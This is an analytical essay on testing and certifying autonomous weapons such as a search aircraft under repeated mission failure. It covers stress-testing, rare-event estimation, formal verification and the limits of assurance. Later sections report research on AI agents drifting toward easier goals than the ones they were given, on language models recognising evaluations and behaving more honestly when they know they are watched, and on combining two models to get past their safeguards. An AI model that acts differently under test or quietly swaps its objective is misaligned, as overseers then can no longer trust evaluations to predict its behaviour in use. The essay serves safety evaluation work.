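The matrix is also good at finding large differences between conditions, but not small ones. Fifteen breakdowns under jamming against three in the control would be strong evidence that failure matters, but six against three could easily be chance. If one condition looks worse than the others, the team should add runs there and replay the late stages of those runs from saved states.

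### Endurance trials at sea

Uncrewed vessels have operated for much longer than 40 hours, but the published results concern endurance rather than repeated mission failure. In 2021, Congress told the Navy to complete 720-hour engine tests before it started developing large uncrewed vessels. The U.S. Navy (2024) reported that by December 2024, six teams had run engine systems for 30 days without human intervention or maintenance. These tests covered only the machinery and involved no missions. The Navy announced which teams had passed but not how many attempts each had needed.

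The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried a more ambitious test with the USX-1 *Defiant*, a 180-foot vessel with no room for a crew. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025), engineers designed it to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention, and its endurance demonstration began on September 4, 2025. TWZ's *USX-1 Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At-Sea Demonstration* (2025) had quoted an engineer at Serco, its builder, who expected a long endurance trial "if everything goes well".

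But Naval Technology's *NOMARS Programme, US* reports that *Defiant* was in port at Long Beach, California, by late September, after travelling another 1,000 nautical miles autonomously. Engineers spent the winter making it more robust, and it returned to the water in February 2026 for final acceptance trials. Naval Technology gives no reason for the return to port and no count of failures.

The defense company Leidos has published the largest totals. *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), a company press release in Seapower Magazine, reports 14,000 hours and more than 200,000 nautical miles of autonomous operation across Leidos's vessels and software. One vessel, *Sea Hunter*, traveled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to California. At the average speed calculated from those totals, the trip would take about six days.

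Leidos describes the 14,000 hours as safe, but does not say how many missions failed or whether any failed in a row. The hours are closer to the control group than to a test of failure runs. Even if all 14,000 hours had been 40-hour failure runs with no breakdowns, those 350 runs would show only that the breakdown rate was below about 0.9%.

The Navy's latest competition also gave companies little reason to look for this kind of fault. The U.S. Navy (2026) offered $15 million, and a chance at production contracts, to each company whose medium-sized uncrewed vessel completed an at-sea test. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel* (Ceder, 2026) reports that all seven entrants completed the first phase and three won contracts for ten vessels each. A company paid for completing a test has good reason to avoid long runs of failure. The Navy could get evidence about such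 runs by paying companies for each one they finish, whether or not the vessel breaks down.

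## Searching simulations for rare breakdowns

If the search aircraft breaks down in 1 failure run out of 100,000, a test of 3,000 simulated runs has about a 3% chance of including a breakdown. Testers can improve those odds by steering the simulator toward conditions that make a breakdown more likely, instead of sampling runs at random.

Searching simulations for rare breakdowns can serve two purposes. Engineers trying to fix a fault need an example of a breakdown, preferably one that could plausibly happen in use. Officials deciding whether to field an autonomous aircraft need an estimate of how often breakdowns occur. A search for examples makes breakdowns far more common than they would be in use, so the share of its runs that end in a breakdown is not an estimate of the real rate.

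### Adaptive stress testing

Simulators normally choose disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, at random. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a search algorithm chooses them and gradually learns which choices lead to a failure. For the search aircraft, the procedure would be:

1. Testers list the disturbances the algorithm can choose, such as the strength of the jamming during each search, and state how likely each value is in use.
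2. The algorithm chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances by one step as the aircraft's software responds.
3. The second step repeats until the aircraft breaks down or completes its 20th failed search.
4. The algorithm receives a score for the run and uses it to choose disturbances for the next one.

The score is the sum of the rewards R from every step:

- R = R_E if the run ends in a breakdown
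- R = −d if the run ends without one
- R = log p(x | s) at every earlier step

Here R_E is a fixed bonus, d measures how far the run was from a breakdown, and p(x | s) is how likely disturbance x is when the simulator is in state s. If the breakdown is an attack on the wrong target, d could be how far the software's score for a weather radar stayed below the detection threshold. Including d lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from a run that was never close.

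Adding the logarithms ranks likely breakdowns above very unlikely ones. Suppose one breakdown needs three disturbances that each have a 1 in 10 chance, while another needs a single disturbance with a 1 in a million chance. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first and −13.8 for the second, so the algorithm ranks the first higher, and it is 1,000 times more likely.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when ACAS X was not instructing them. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation of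 two-aircraft encounters found none.

The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the algorithm was steering toward one, so these percentages are not collision rates. The search still produced useful examples, including three-aircraft cases in which ACAS X told all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate because the messages coordinating each pair conflicted. The developers already knew of this problem, but the wider results contributed to the system's certification.

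ACAS X also had an internal memory that the researchers could not read or save. They recorded the random seeds that generated each disturbance, so they could return to any earlier point by rerunning the simulation from the start with the same seeds. Testers could do the same with a search aircraft whose manufacturer keeps its memory secret. Replaying 14 failed searches would take about 17 minutes at 100 times real speed.

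Longer runs are harder to search. The ACAS X runs had at most 50 steps, but a 40-hour run with a new disturbance every second has 144,000, and the algorithm would have difficulty learning which disturbances mattered. A team could have the algorithm choose one jamming pattern for each of the mission's 20 searches, which leaves only 20 choices, or start each run from a state saved after the 14th failure.

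A variant of the method compares two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators and rewarded the algorithm for near collisions that happened with only one of them. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found near collisions unique to ACAS X from 10 of them and unique to TCAS from 22. For failure runs, both simulators could contain the same search aircraft, with its memory left intact in one and reset before each search in the other. The algorithm would then search specifically for breakdowns that ordinary trials miss because they reset the aircraft's memory.

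### Boundary search

Sometimes a team wants to map where breakdowns begin rather than find individual examples. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) define a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. Their Range Adversarial Planning Tool, built at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, simulates some scenarios and fits a statistical model to the results. It then picks new scenarios where performance seems to change sharply or where there is little data.

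The tool covered almost all of the known boundaries of a two-input test function with less than half as many samples as an evenly spread design. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of samples it needed. The team also used it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a waypoint and then a recovery point before its battery ran out, with three movable obstacles in the way.

For the search aircraft, the inputs might be the number of failures and the strength of the jamming. The simulation search might show that breakdowns begin after 22 failures under light jamming, 14 under moderate jamming and 18 under heavy jamming, because the software detects heavy jamming more easily than moderate jamming. A team that had assumed the strongest jamming was the hardest test would then know to run its flights under moderate jamming with about 14 failures.

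Randomness blurs these boundaries. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random ocean currents and navigation errors. The same scenario could succeed on one run and send the vehicle through a no-go area on the next. When they tested the search method on artificial boundaries, its advantage shrank as the boundary got wider, until the method was spreading its samples evenly. Random differences have a long time to build up over the search aircraft's 20 searches, so its boundary could be very wide.

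*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* reports that naval test facilities have used the tool to find environmental conditions that trigger faults in underwater vehicles' safety behavior. The Department of Defense also lists the tool as a resource for boundary testing, which the department says needs sufficiently representative simulations. But the tool varies only the inputs that testers give it, so if every scenario starts with the system's memory empty, it will not find a change in behavior that first appears at the 14th failure.

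### Fuzz testing and steered faults

Fuzz testing means giving software large numbers of invalid or unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. The Department of Defense includes it in failure path testing. A fuzzer, the program that generates these inputs, might send the search aircraft's software impossible positions, timestamps in the wrong order or a sensor reading that never changes.

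This method requires few resources, and testers do not have to estimate how likely each input is. It works best for crashes, which are easy to recognize. Like other failure path tests, it can easily miss a corrupted map.

Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, used a more directed method to test a simulated ground vehicle following a leader in a convoy. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most useful test cases, corrupted the vehicle's GPS data by blocking the signal, shifting the reported position by a fixed distance, or adding an error that grew over time. The algorithm found many more conditions that caused failures than random changes did.

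A shift of 1.1 meters combined with a drift of 0.1 meters per second was enough to cause a failure, though the total error after a minute would be only about 7 meters. Some of the failures were missed deadlines rather than breakdowns, and the errors grew within a single mission. But a team could adapt the method to runs of repeated failure by letting the algorithm introduce small errors that persist from one search to the next.

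### Simulator flaws and empty searches

Search algorithms are good at finding mistakes in a simulator because they receive the same bonus for an unrealistic breakdown as for a real one. Some of the near collisions in the ACAS X study happened when a pilot suddenly flew toward another aircraft. ACAS X would have alerted the pilots to nearby traffic earlier, but the simulator left out the effect of those alerts. Lee and colleagues therefore considered these cases even less likely than their model implied. In another case, they were unsure whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

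Testers might find that the search aircraft attacks a weather radar only when the simulator wrongly lets the radar's signal pass through a hill. Experts should examine each breakdown before anyone changes the aircraft's software, and the team should try to reproduce the important ones in another simulator or on the range.

The probabilities assigned to disturbances can mislead testers too, because an enemy can deliberately repeat a jamming pattern that would rarely occur by chance. For a weapon, it makes sense to apply the likelihood term to weather and sensor noise, and let the algorithm choose freely among the actions the enemy is known to be capable of.

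A search that finds no breakdowns is only weak evidence that none exist. When a search by Lee and colleagues ended without a near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one. The zero-breakdown bound does not help, because it assumes that testers sampled the runs at random. A team can get some idea of how good its search is by planting faults, as it can with a detector.

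### Importance sampling

Testers can make breakdowns more common and still estimate their true rate if they correct for the change afterward. In importance sampling, they run the simulator with altered probabilities and give each run y a weight:

w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

Here p(y) is the run's probability under realistic conditions, and q(y) is its probability under the altered ones. To estimate the breakdown rate, testers add up the weights of the runs that ended in a breakdown and divide by the total number of runs.

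Suppose each search has a 5% chance of producing a strong false echo, and the aircraft breaks down if this happens in at least eight of 20 searches. The true breakdown rate is about 1 in 350,000. If testers raise the chance of an echo to 30%, about 23% of runs break down. A run with exactly eight echoes has a weight of:

(0.05 / 0.30)⁸ × (0.95 / 0.70)¹² ≈ 0.000023

With 1,000 altered runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 8% of the true rate. Random simulation would need about 53 million runs to be as precise.

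The method works this well only because the testers knew what caused the breakdown. Suppose the aircraft also breaks down in 1 of every 1,000 runs with no false echoes. Runs with no false echoes make up 36% of runs in realistic conditions but less than 0.1% of altered runs, so the altered test would almost certainly miss this kind of breakdown. If it did include one, that run's weight of about 449 would raise the estimated breakdown rate to about 45%.

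Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that long runs make this problem worse. A run's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so small differences can multiply into an enormous one. It may be manageable to alter one probability in each of 20 searches, but probably not to alter 144,000 steps.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities alone. Testers choose a series of warning levels that lead toward a breakdown, save each run that reaches the first level, and start several new runs from each saved state. They do the same at every later level. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, this turns one very small probability into a product of larger ones. With four warning levels before the breakdown, it is:

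P(breakdown) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₂) × P(L₄ | L₃) × P(breakdown | L₄)

Suppose engineers have improved the search aircraft so that its detection threshold rarely drifts far during 20 jammed searches. Counting the breakdown itself as the fifth level, each level has a 10% chance of being the next one a run reaches, so the true breakdown rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs at each level, the results might be:

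| Level | What the run must reach by the 20th failure | Runs that reach it | Estimated chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold below 90% of its original value | 104 | 10.4% |
| 2 | Threshold below 80% | 93 | 0.97% |
| 3 | Threshold below 70% | 110 | 0.11% |
| 4 | Threshold below 60% | 98 | 0.010% |
| 5 | Aircraft reports a weather radar as a target | 101 | 0.0011% |

The first 1,000 runs start from the beginning, and 104 of them reach the first level. The next 1,000 start from those 104 saved states, about ten from each. Testers must give the new runs fresh random noise, or the copies may repeat the original run.

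If the runs were independent, with n runs per level and a chance pₖ of reaching level k, the relative error would be about:

√(Σ (1 − pₖ) / (n pₖ)) = √(5 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 21%

Random simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to reach the same precision, which would take about a year on 100 machines at 100 times real speed. The 5,000 splitting runs would take less than 20 hours, because most of them start partway through.

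The 21% figure understates the error, because runs that branch from the same state share a history. Even if every saved state were equally likely to lead to a breakdown, only about a third of the states saved at the first level would have descendants among the final breakdowns. Testers can estimate the real error by repeating the whole procedure ten times and seeing how much the answers vary. That takes 50,000 runs, still far fewer than 2.2 million.

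### Choosing the warning levels

Testers rarely know in advance which levels about 10% of runs will reach. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes an adaptive version of splitting that sets each level during the test by discarding a fixed share of the runs. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies adaptive splitting to a simulated vehicle controller and measures how close each run comes to breaking a traffic rule.

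The number of failures is a natural warning level when the aircraft can still succeed. If each search independently has a 50% chance of failing, about 6% of runs get through four searches without a success. Levels at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 failures would then divide a 1 in a million event into five steps, each with about a 6% chance. But in a forced-failure test every run reaches 20 failures, so the count does not separate dangerous runs from safe ones. A better warning in that case is how far the aircraft has drifted from normal runs at the same point.

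Drift is a poor warning of a sudden breakdown. Suppose that, besides the gradual fault, 1 run in 10,000 breaks down because of a clock error unrelated to the detection threshold. The first 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of including one of these breakdowns, and all the later runs start from states where the threshold has drifted. Testers would therefore usually miss the clock error and estimate a breakdown rate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 11 in 100,000.

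Some breakdowns have no obvious warning signs. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. The ideal warning score would be the chance that the agent will eventually do this, but calculating that chance is as hard as the original problem. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning the levels from data, including a language model's internal activity, instead of having experts write a score.

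### Tests on language models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of work on language models as being at an early stage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied a form of splitting to a small story-writing model. They paused partly written stories, grouped them by a warning score, and made more copies in groups with few stories than in crowded ones. Each copy carried a share of its group's probability, so the final estimate was correct on average whatever warning score they used.

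The score still made a large difference to precision. For one opening, about 1 story in 80,000 turned toxic. When the researchers grouped stories at random, 91% of their attempts estimated the rate as zero. Random sampling with the same budget of 14,336 stories would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time, so splitting with a useless score was worse than not splitting.

Scoring the toxicity of the unfinished text was also less efficient than random sampling, probably because the first few words reveal little about how a story will end. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and switched to the toxicity score later. It was about twice as efficient as random sampling, compared with 440 times in the ideal example above. This suggests trying the search aircraft's map and sensor weights as early warnings, since they may change before its flight path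 does.

Splitting also lets testers reuse the same runs to estimate the new rate if lawyers or commanders later widen the definition of a breakdown, as Liu and colleagues showed. Importance sampling may not allow this, because the altered simulator may never have produced the newly included cases.

When it works, importance sampling can save much more computing. Yang and colleagues adjusted a language model's parameters to make it produce a chosen rare event more often, then used weights to correct the estimate. For their most easily checked events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computing used for the adjustment. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. This might be enough to tell 1 in a billion from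 1 in a million, but not 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

The direction of a method's errors sometimes matters more than its average accuracy. Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with other methods on very small language models and found that the ranking depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates. Splitting usually did best when they penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. Underestimating the breakdown rate of an armed aircraft could put a dangerous weapon into use, while overestimating it would mainly cause extra testing and delay, so testers have reason to favor a method that tends to overestimate. An estimate of zero shows only that the method found no breakdowns, and the true rate may be higher.

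None of these language-model experiments put an agent through a long series of failed tasks. A team could try this by saving an agent's record after each failure and branching new attempts from the most worrying records. One possible warning score is the strength of the internal activity pattern for "desperate", which Anthropic saw grow after each failed attempt. The team would first need to check whether this score predicts breakdowns in the agent under test.

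## What certification before fielding cannot establish for learned components

Suppose the search aircraft has completed 2,995 failure runs in an accurate simulator without a breakdown. An official can then certify it by formally declaring that it meets stated requirements for a stated use. But the certificate covers the aircraft that troops will operate months later, when its memory and surroundings may differ from those in the tests.

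Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim might be that the aircraft never leaves its assigned area, and the evidence might be its recorded tracks from 2,995 runs. The argument explains why those tracks are a good guide to how the aircraft will fly in a war. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case for AI agents, because a team can satisfy every procedural requirement for testing without examining the argument.

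### How certification works for ordinary software

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, assigns each piece of software a level from A to E. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires the most evidence. Developers write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to check that none of it is there without a reason.

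At levels A to C, developers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a hand-written rule sends the search aircraft home after five failed searches in a row. If no test includes five failures in a row, the coverage report will show that the instruction to go home never ran, and the developers must add a test or explain the gap. For ordinary software, this check can expose an untested response to repeated failure.

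Test coverage, which measures how much of a program has run during testing, cannot show whether a trained network has been tested under repeated mission failures. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Repeated failures would change the numbers passing through the network, but not which parts of it run.

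The requirement "do not report a weather radar as a target" might influence millions of weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and nobody can trace it to the ones that implement it. The behavior comes from the training examples, so developers have to show that the examples were adequate.

Full code coverage does not guarantee that ordinary software works correctly either. The Patriot missile system's code for converting clock ticks into seconds would have counted as covered after a single tick, but its error took hours to become dangerous.

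### Where civil aviation's new rules stand

Regulators accept that the old methods are insufficient for learned components, but they had not finished the replacements by late 2026. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

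EASA's technical guidance covers more than the proposed rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present. The search aircraft would count as advanced automation, but a civil regulator would not be responsible for approving it as a weapon.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organizations, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They had hoped to publish it in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group, still listed it as a draft with a target date of December 31. The first version will be narrow. According to a presentation on a 2025 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only components that learn from labeled examples before use and do not adapt afterward,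 and only up to level C. For the search aircraft, that would probably mean:

| Part of the aircraft | Does the first version cover it? |
|---|---|
| Frozen detector that only advises an operator | Yes, if a mistake would do limited harm |
| Frozen detector that chooses what to attack | Probably not, because a mistake could be catastrophic |
| Detector that keeps learning in the field | No |
| Search strategy learned by reinforcement learning | No |
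| Map of past searches | No, unless a learned component produces it |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will also start with components that are frozen before use. This is sensible, but a frozen detector may still use a map that 20 failed searches have corrupted.

The FAA also wants more emphasis on the finished component and less on the process that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects developers to show how sensitive a model is to small changes in its inputs, and to show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs. If the detector reads the map, that range includes maps from late in a failure run, so a reviewer could use the second expectation to ask for them.

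### What mathematical proofs can cover

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, instead of testing a sample. For a neural network, a program can calculate the range of values that each neuron could produce. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the detector reports a radar only when this value exceeds 1.2, no inputs in those ranges can cause a report.

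Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Networks in past competitions ranged from aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

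The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the range of inputs a proof must cover as well as on the network's size. A proof about a very large image classifier may cover changes to only a few pixels of one picture, while a smaller network can be harder to verify over a wide range of inputs. For the search aircraft, a tool might prove that no 1% change to a recorded weather radar signal would make the detector report it as a target. That proof would not cover a different weather radar, and nobody can write a mathematical definition that covers all weather radars.

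Verification becomes much harder when the network's output affects its next input, as it does when software steers an aircraft. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the problem by its starting states, possible disturbances, unsafe states and a fixed number of time steps. The verifier has to show that no permitted path reaches an unsafe state within those steps.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating exactly which states the system could reach is generally intractable. A verifier instead calculates a larger set that is certain to contain them all, then starts the next step from that set. Because the excess can grow at every step, this method can make a safe system look dangerous, but never the reverse.

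Suppose the aircraft starts within one kilometer of its planned track, and each correction removes half of the remaining error. A crude verifier might calculate the range of errors and the range of corrections separately. It would then have to allow for an aircraft that is one kilometer off course and turns 500 meters further away. The results would be:

| Steps | Largest real error | Largest error the verifier has to allow |
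|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 m | 1.5 km |
| 5 | 31 m | 7.6 km |
| 10 | 1 m | 58 km |
| 20 | 1 mm | 3,325 km |

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods for verifying these feedback systems often greatly overestimated how far a system could stray. For example, a verifier might be unable to rule out that an aircraft has left the continent by step 20, when it is actually almost perfectly on course. Newer tools track the link between an error and its correction, which would solve this simple example. They can also split the starting states into smaller sets, but dividing each of six variables into ten parts produces a million sets to check.

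*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports better performance from combining the usual forward calculation with one that works backward from a target set of states. Standard test problems in this field still tend to last only a few dozen steps. A search aircraft making one decision per second would make 144,000 decisions during 20 two-hour searches.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the long calculation by finding a set of safe states that the system can never leave. They then have to check only that one step from anywhere in the set leads back into it. Suppose the software lowers its detection threshold by 5% after each failure, but a hand-written rule stops it at 60% of its original value:

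new threshold = max(60%, 0.95 × old threshold)

If the old threshold is between 60% and 100%, so is the new one. The proof takes one line and holds for any number of failures. It rules out the gradual fall below 40% that caused the breakdown in the earlier simulator example, but testers still have to establish whether 60% is safe. Designers who want such proofs should therefore put simple limits on any values the aircraft carries over from one search to the next.

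### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO organizations. They extracted 240 testing practices and asked what each one takes for granted about the system under test. The answers came down to eight assumptions, which a long failure run could undermine in these ways:

| What testers assume | How a failure run could undermine it |
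|---|---|
| They can define and group the system's possible behavior | Two searches in the same category turn out differently because of what came before |
| They can specify its inputs | Earlier failures affect where the aircraft points its sensors |
| The tools and systems it connects to stay the same | An agent that keeps failing tries a data source nobody tested |
| Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Each failure changes the memory that the next attempt uses |
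| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Twenty failures alter the memory but not the software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The system starts pursuing an easier goal |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | One aircraft's corrupted map becomes another's input |
| A person can supervise it | An operator who has dismissed 15 routine alerts dismisses the 16th |

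The study is about language-model agents in military command, so some of the assumptions it questions are less doubtful for a search aircraft. A fixed set of sensors and radios, for example, is easier to test than an agent that can choose its own tools. The researchers inferred these weaknesses from how agents work and did not demonstrate them in military tests. They relied on public documents, so classified programs may have solved some of the problems.

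They cite an experiment on two language models to challenge the assumption that safe components make a safe system. Attackers who targeted either model alone got unsafe output less than 3% of the time, but attackers who combined the two succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate attacks rather than a run of failures, but it shows why a team should not treat certificates for separate components as a certificate for the whole system.

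Richard and colleagues describe two military staffs that give a planning agent identical inputs and receive different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so small differences can grow over a long task. Testers therefore cannot judge an update by checking whether the agent still produces the same output. They have to compare how often a behavior occurs over many runs before and after the update.

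The assumption that the objective stays stable is the hardest to check, because an agent has to divide a broad goal into smaller ones. The search aircraft, for example, might come to avoid empty valleys instead of looking for radars. Richard and colleagues found several proposed ways to measure such drift but no accepted standard, so a certificate that names only the original goal offers little assurance about the goals the system will pursue.

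### How evidence ages without a software change

Certification usually relies on version control, in which engineers report each change to the software and someone decides what to retest. If only the system's memory changes, the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts another test.

In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent tracks activity at sea while naval officers change shifts. It passes on its earlier conclusions with the original observations, without marking which is which, so a new officer might treat an old guess as a sighting. The agent may have been accurate when testers examined it, but they never tested it on this accumulated mixture of observations and guesses.

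The experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that some kinds of memory are especially unreliable. Their agents got much worse at answering questions that depended on a whole series of updates, such as how many times a value had changed, even when they had access to the full history. An agent must also track a series of events to know how many failures have occurred since the last success, so if a safeguard depends on that number, ordinary software should count it.

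The simplest way to keep test evidence current is to freeze the memory too, by restoring the tested version before every mission. But a system may need its memory to do its job. Suppose a stationary radar is in one of ten valleys, and an aircraft with a perfect sensor can check two valleys per mission. If the aircraft remembers which valleys it has checked, it finds the radar in five missions at most, and in three on average. If its memory is reset before each mission, it picks two valleys at random each time, takes five missions on average, and has an 11% chance of not finding the radar within ten.

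Under jamming, keeping the memory could instead be worse than deleting it, because an aircraft with a corrupted map might never return to the right valley. Whether to keep the memory therefore depends on how often the map is wrong. A compromise would be to keep the memory for a limited number of searches, or to delete only the entries made while the sensor was unreliable, if the aircraft can identify them.

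Another option is to freeze the parts that choose actions and let only the memory change. This makes the source of a change in behavior easier to find, but the earlier evidence still becomes outdated because the frozen parts act on what the memory contains.

### Systems that recognize a test

Certification also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Until 2015, Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption by selling diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully controlled pollution only during the tests.

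Language models can often recognize tests without anyone programming them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people did better on transcripts of AI agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats.

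A model that recognizes a test could look more honest during it than it would be in use. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models hid or distorted relevant information less often when they were aware of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

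A forced-failure test may be unusually easy for a model to detect, because in real operations someone would probably intervene before an agent received the same refusal 20 times. A model that classifies the situation as artificial might follow the rules more carefully, or might break them because its actions appear to have no real consequences. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic messages, varying the causes of failure, and starting from records of real missions. They can also run the same test with and without an obvious clue, such as a file called "test range", and see whether the behavior changes.

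The search aircraft's detector could behave differently in testing than in the field, even without any awareness of being tested. If every civilian radar in its training data was recorded at the same test range, the detector might have learned to recognize the range's background signals instead of the radars. It would then reject civilian radars reliably on that range but fail to reject them elsewhere. Testing at a second site would help expose this.

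### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support broad claims about an agent's behavior, but that narrower ones may be possible as the methods mature. For the search aircraft, four such claims might be:

| Type of claim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | The claim covers up to 20 failed searches against three named types of jammer | The enemy may use a fourth type |
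| Acceptable sequence of actions | The aircraft checks every possible target with a second sensor before reporting it | Nobody can list every unacceptable sequence |
| Enforced rule | Separate software blocks any attack outside the assigned area | It needs an accurate position |
| Measured variation | In repeated runs from the same starting memory, the false-report rate stays between 1% and 3% | The range may not hold for a different memory |

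The idea of a limited mission comes partly from driverless cars, whose makers state the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to define because an enemy is trying to change them. A rule that software can enforce is less exposed to this problem because it applies whatever the enemy does, provided the information it relies on is correct.

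Precise rules also have limits. A program can check whether an agent had permission before it acted, but cannot easily check whether the agent served "the commander's intent", because that phrase has no exact definition. If a system behaves partly at random, developers may have to promise that it will follow a rule with at least a stated probability, and proving this runs into the same statistical limits as proving a low breakdown rate.

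These claims are less impressive than "the aircraft is safe after repeated failure", but an official can limit the approval to the conditions they cover. With a broad claim, the official can't tell when it stops applying.

### The case for certifying some systems anyway

A critic could reasonably object that nobody holds people to this standard. Armed forces send pilots to war after a limited number of training flights, without first requiring them to complete 2,995 failed missions. People also carry memories between missions, become tired or frustrated, and change in ways that no document records. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Refusing to field an autonomous system because the evidence about it is incomplete could leave the job to people who make more mistakes.

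This is a strong argument against demanding certainty, but it does not show that the evidence for learned software is as good as the evidence for human crews. Commanders have long experience of how crews respond to failure, and they can ask a pilot what went wrong. Different pilots also tend to make different mistakes. A dangerous habit in one pilot puts one aircraft at risk, but the same behavior in software shared by 1,000 aircraft could affect all of them.

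Software also has advantages over human crews. Testers can put identical copies through thousands of simulated failure runs, which they could never do with a pilot, and one correction can repair every copy. To compare the two most fairly, testers would put crews and software through the same searches under jamming and count the mistakes each made.

Conventional weapons also enter service with incomplete evidence. If a new missile succeeds in all 30 test firings, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the same 95% bound. But each missile normally starts from the same condition, unaffected by earlier misses, and engineers can use well-understood physics to predict what will happen between the conditions they tested. Neither advantage applies to a search aircraft whose learned detector relies on a map from 20 earlier searches.

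Civil aviation has shown that some learned components can go through certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would show that it met the rules. The case was easy by design, because the network was at level D and the pilot could ignore its advice. The network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which could give testers correct answers to compare with the network's.

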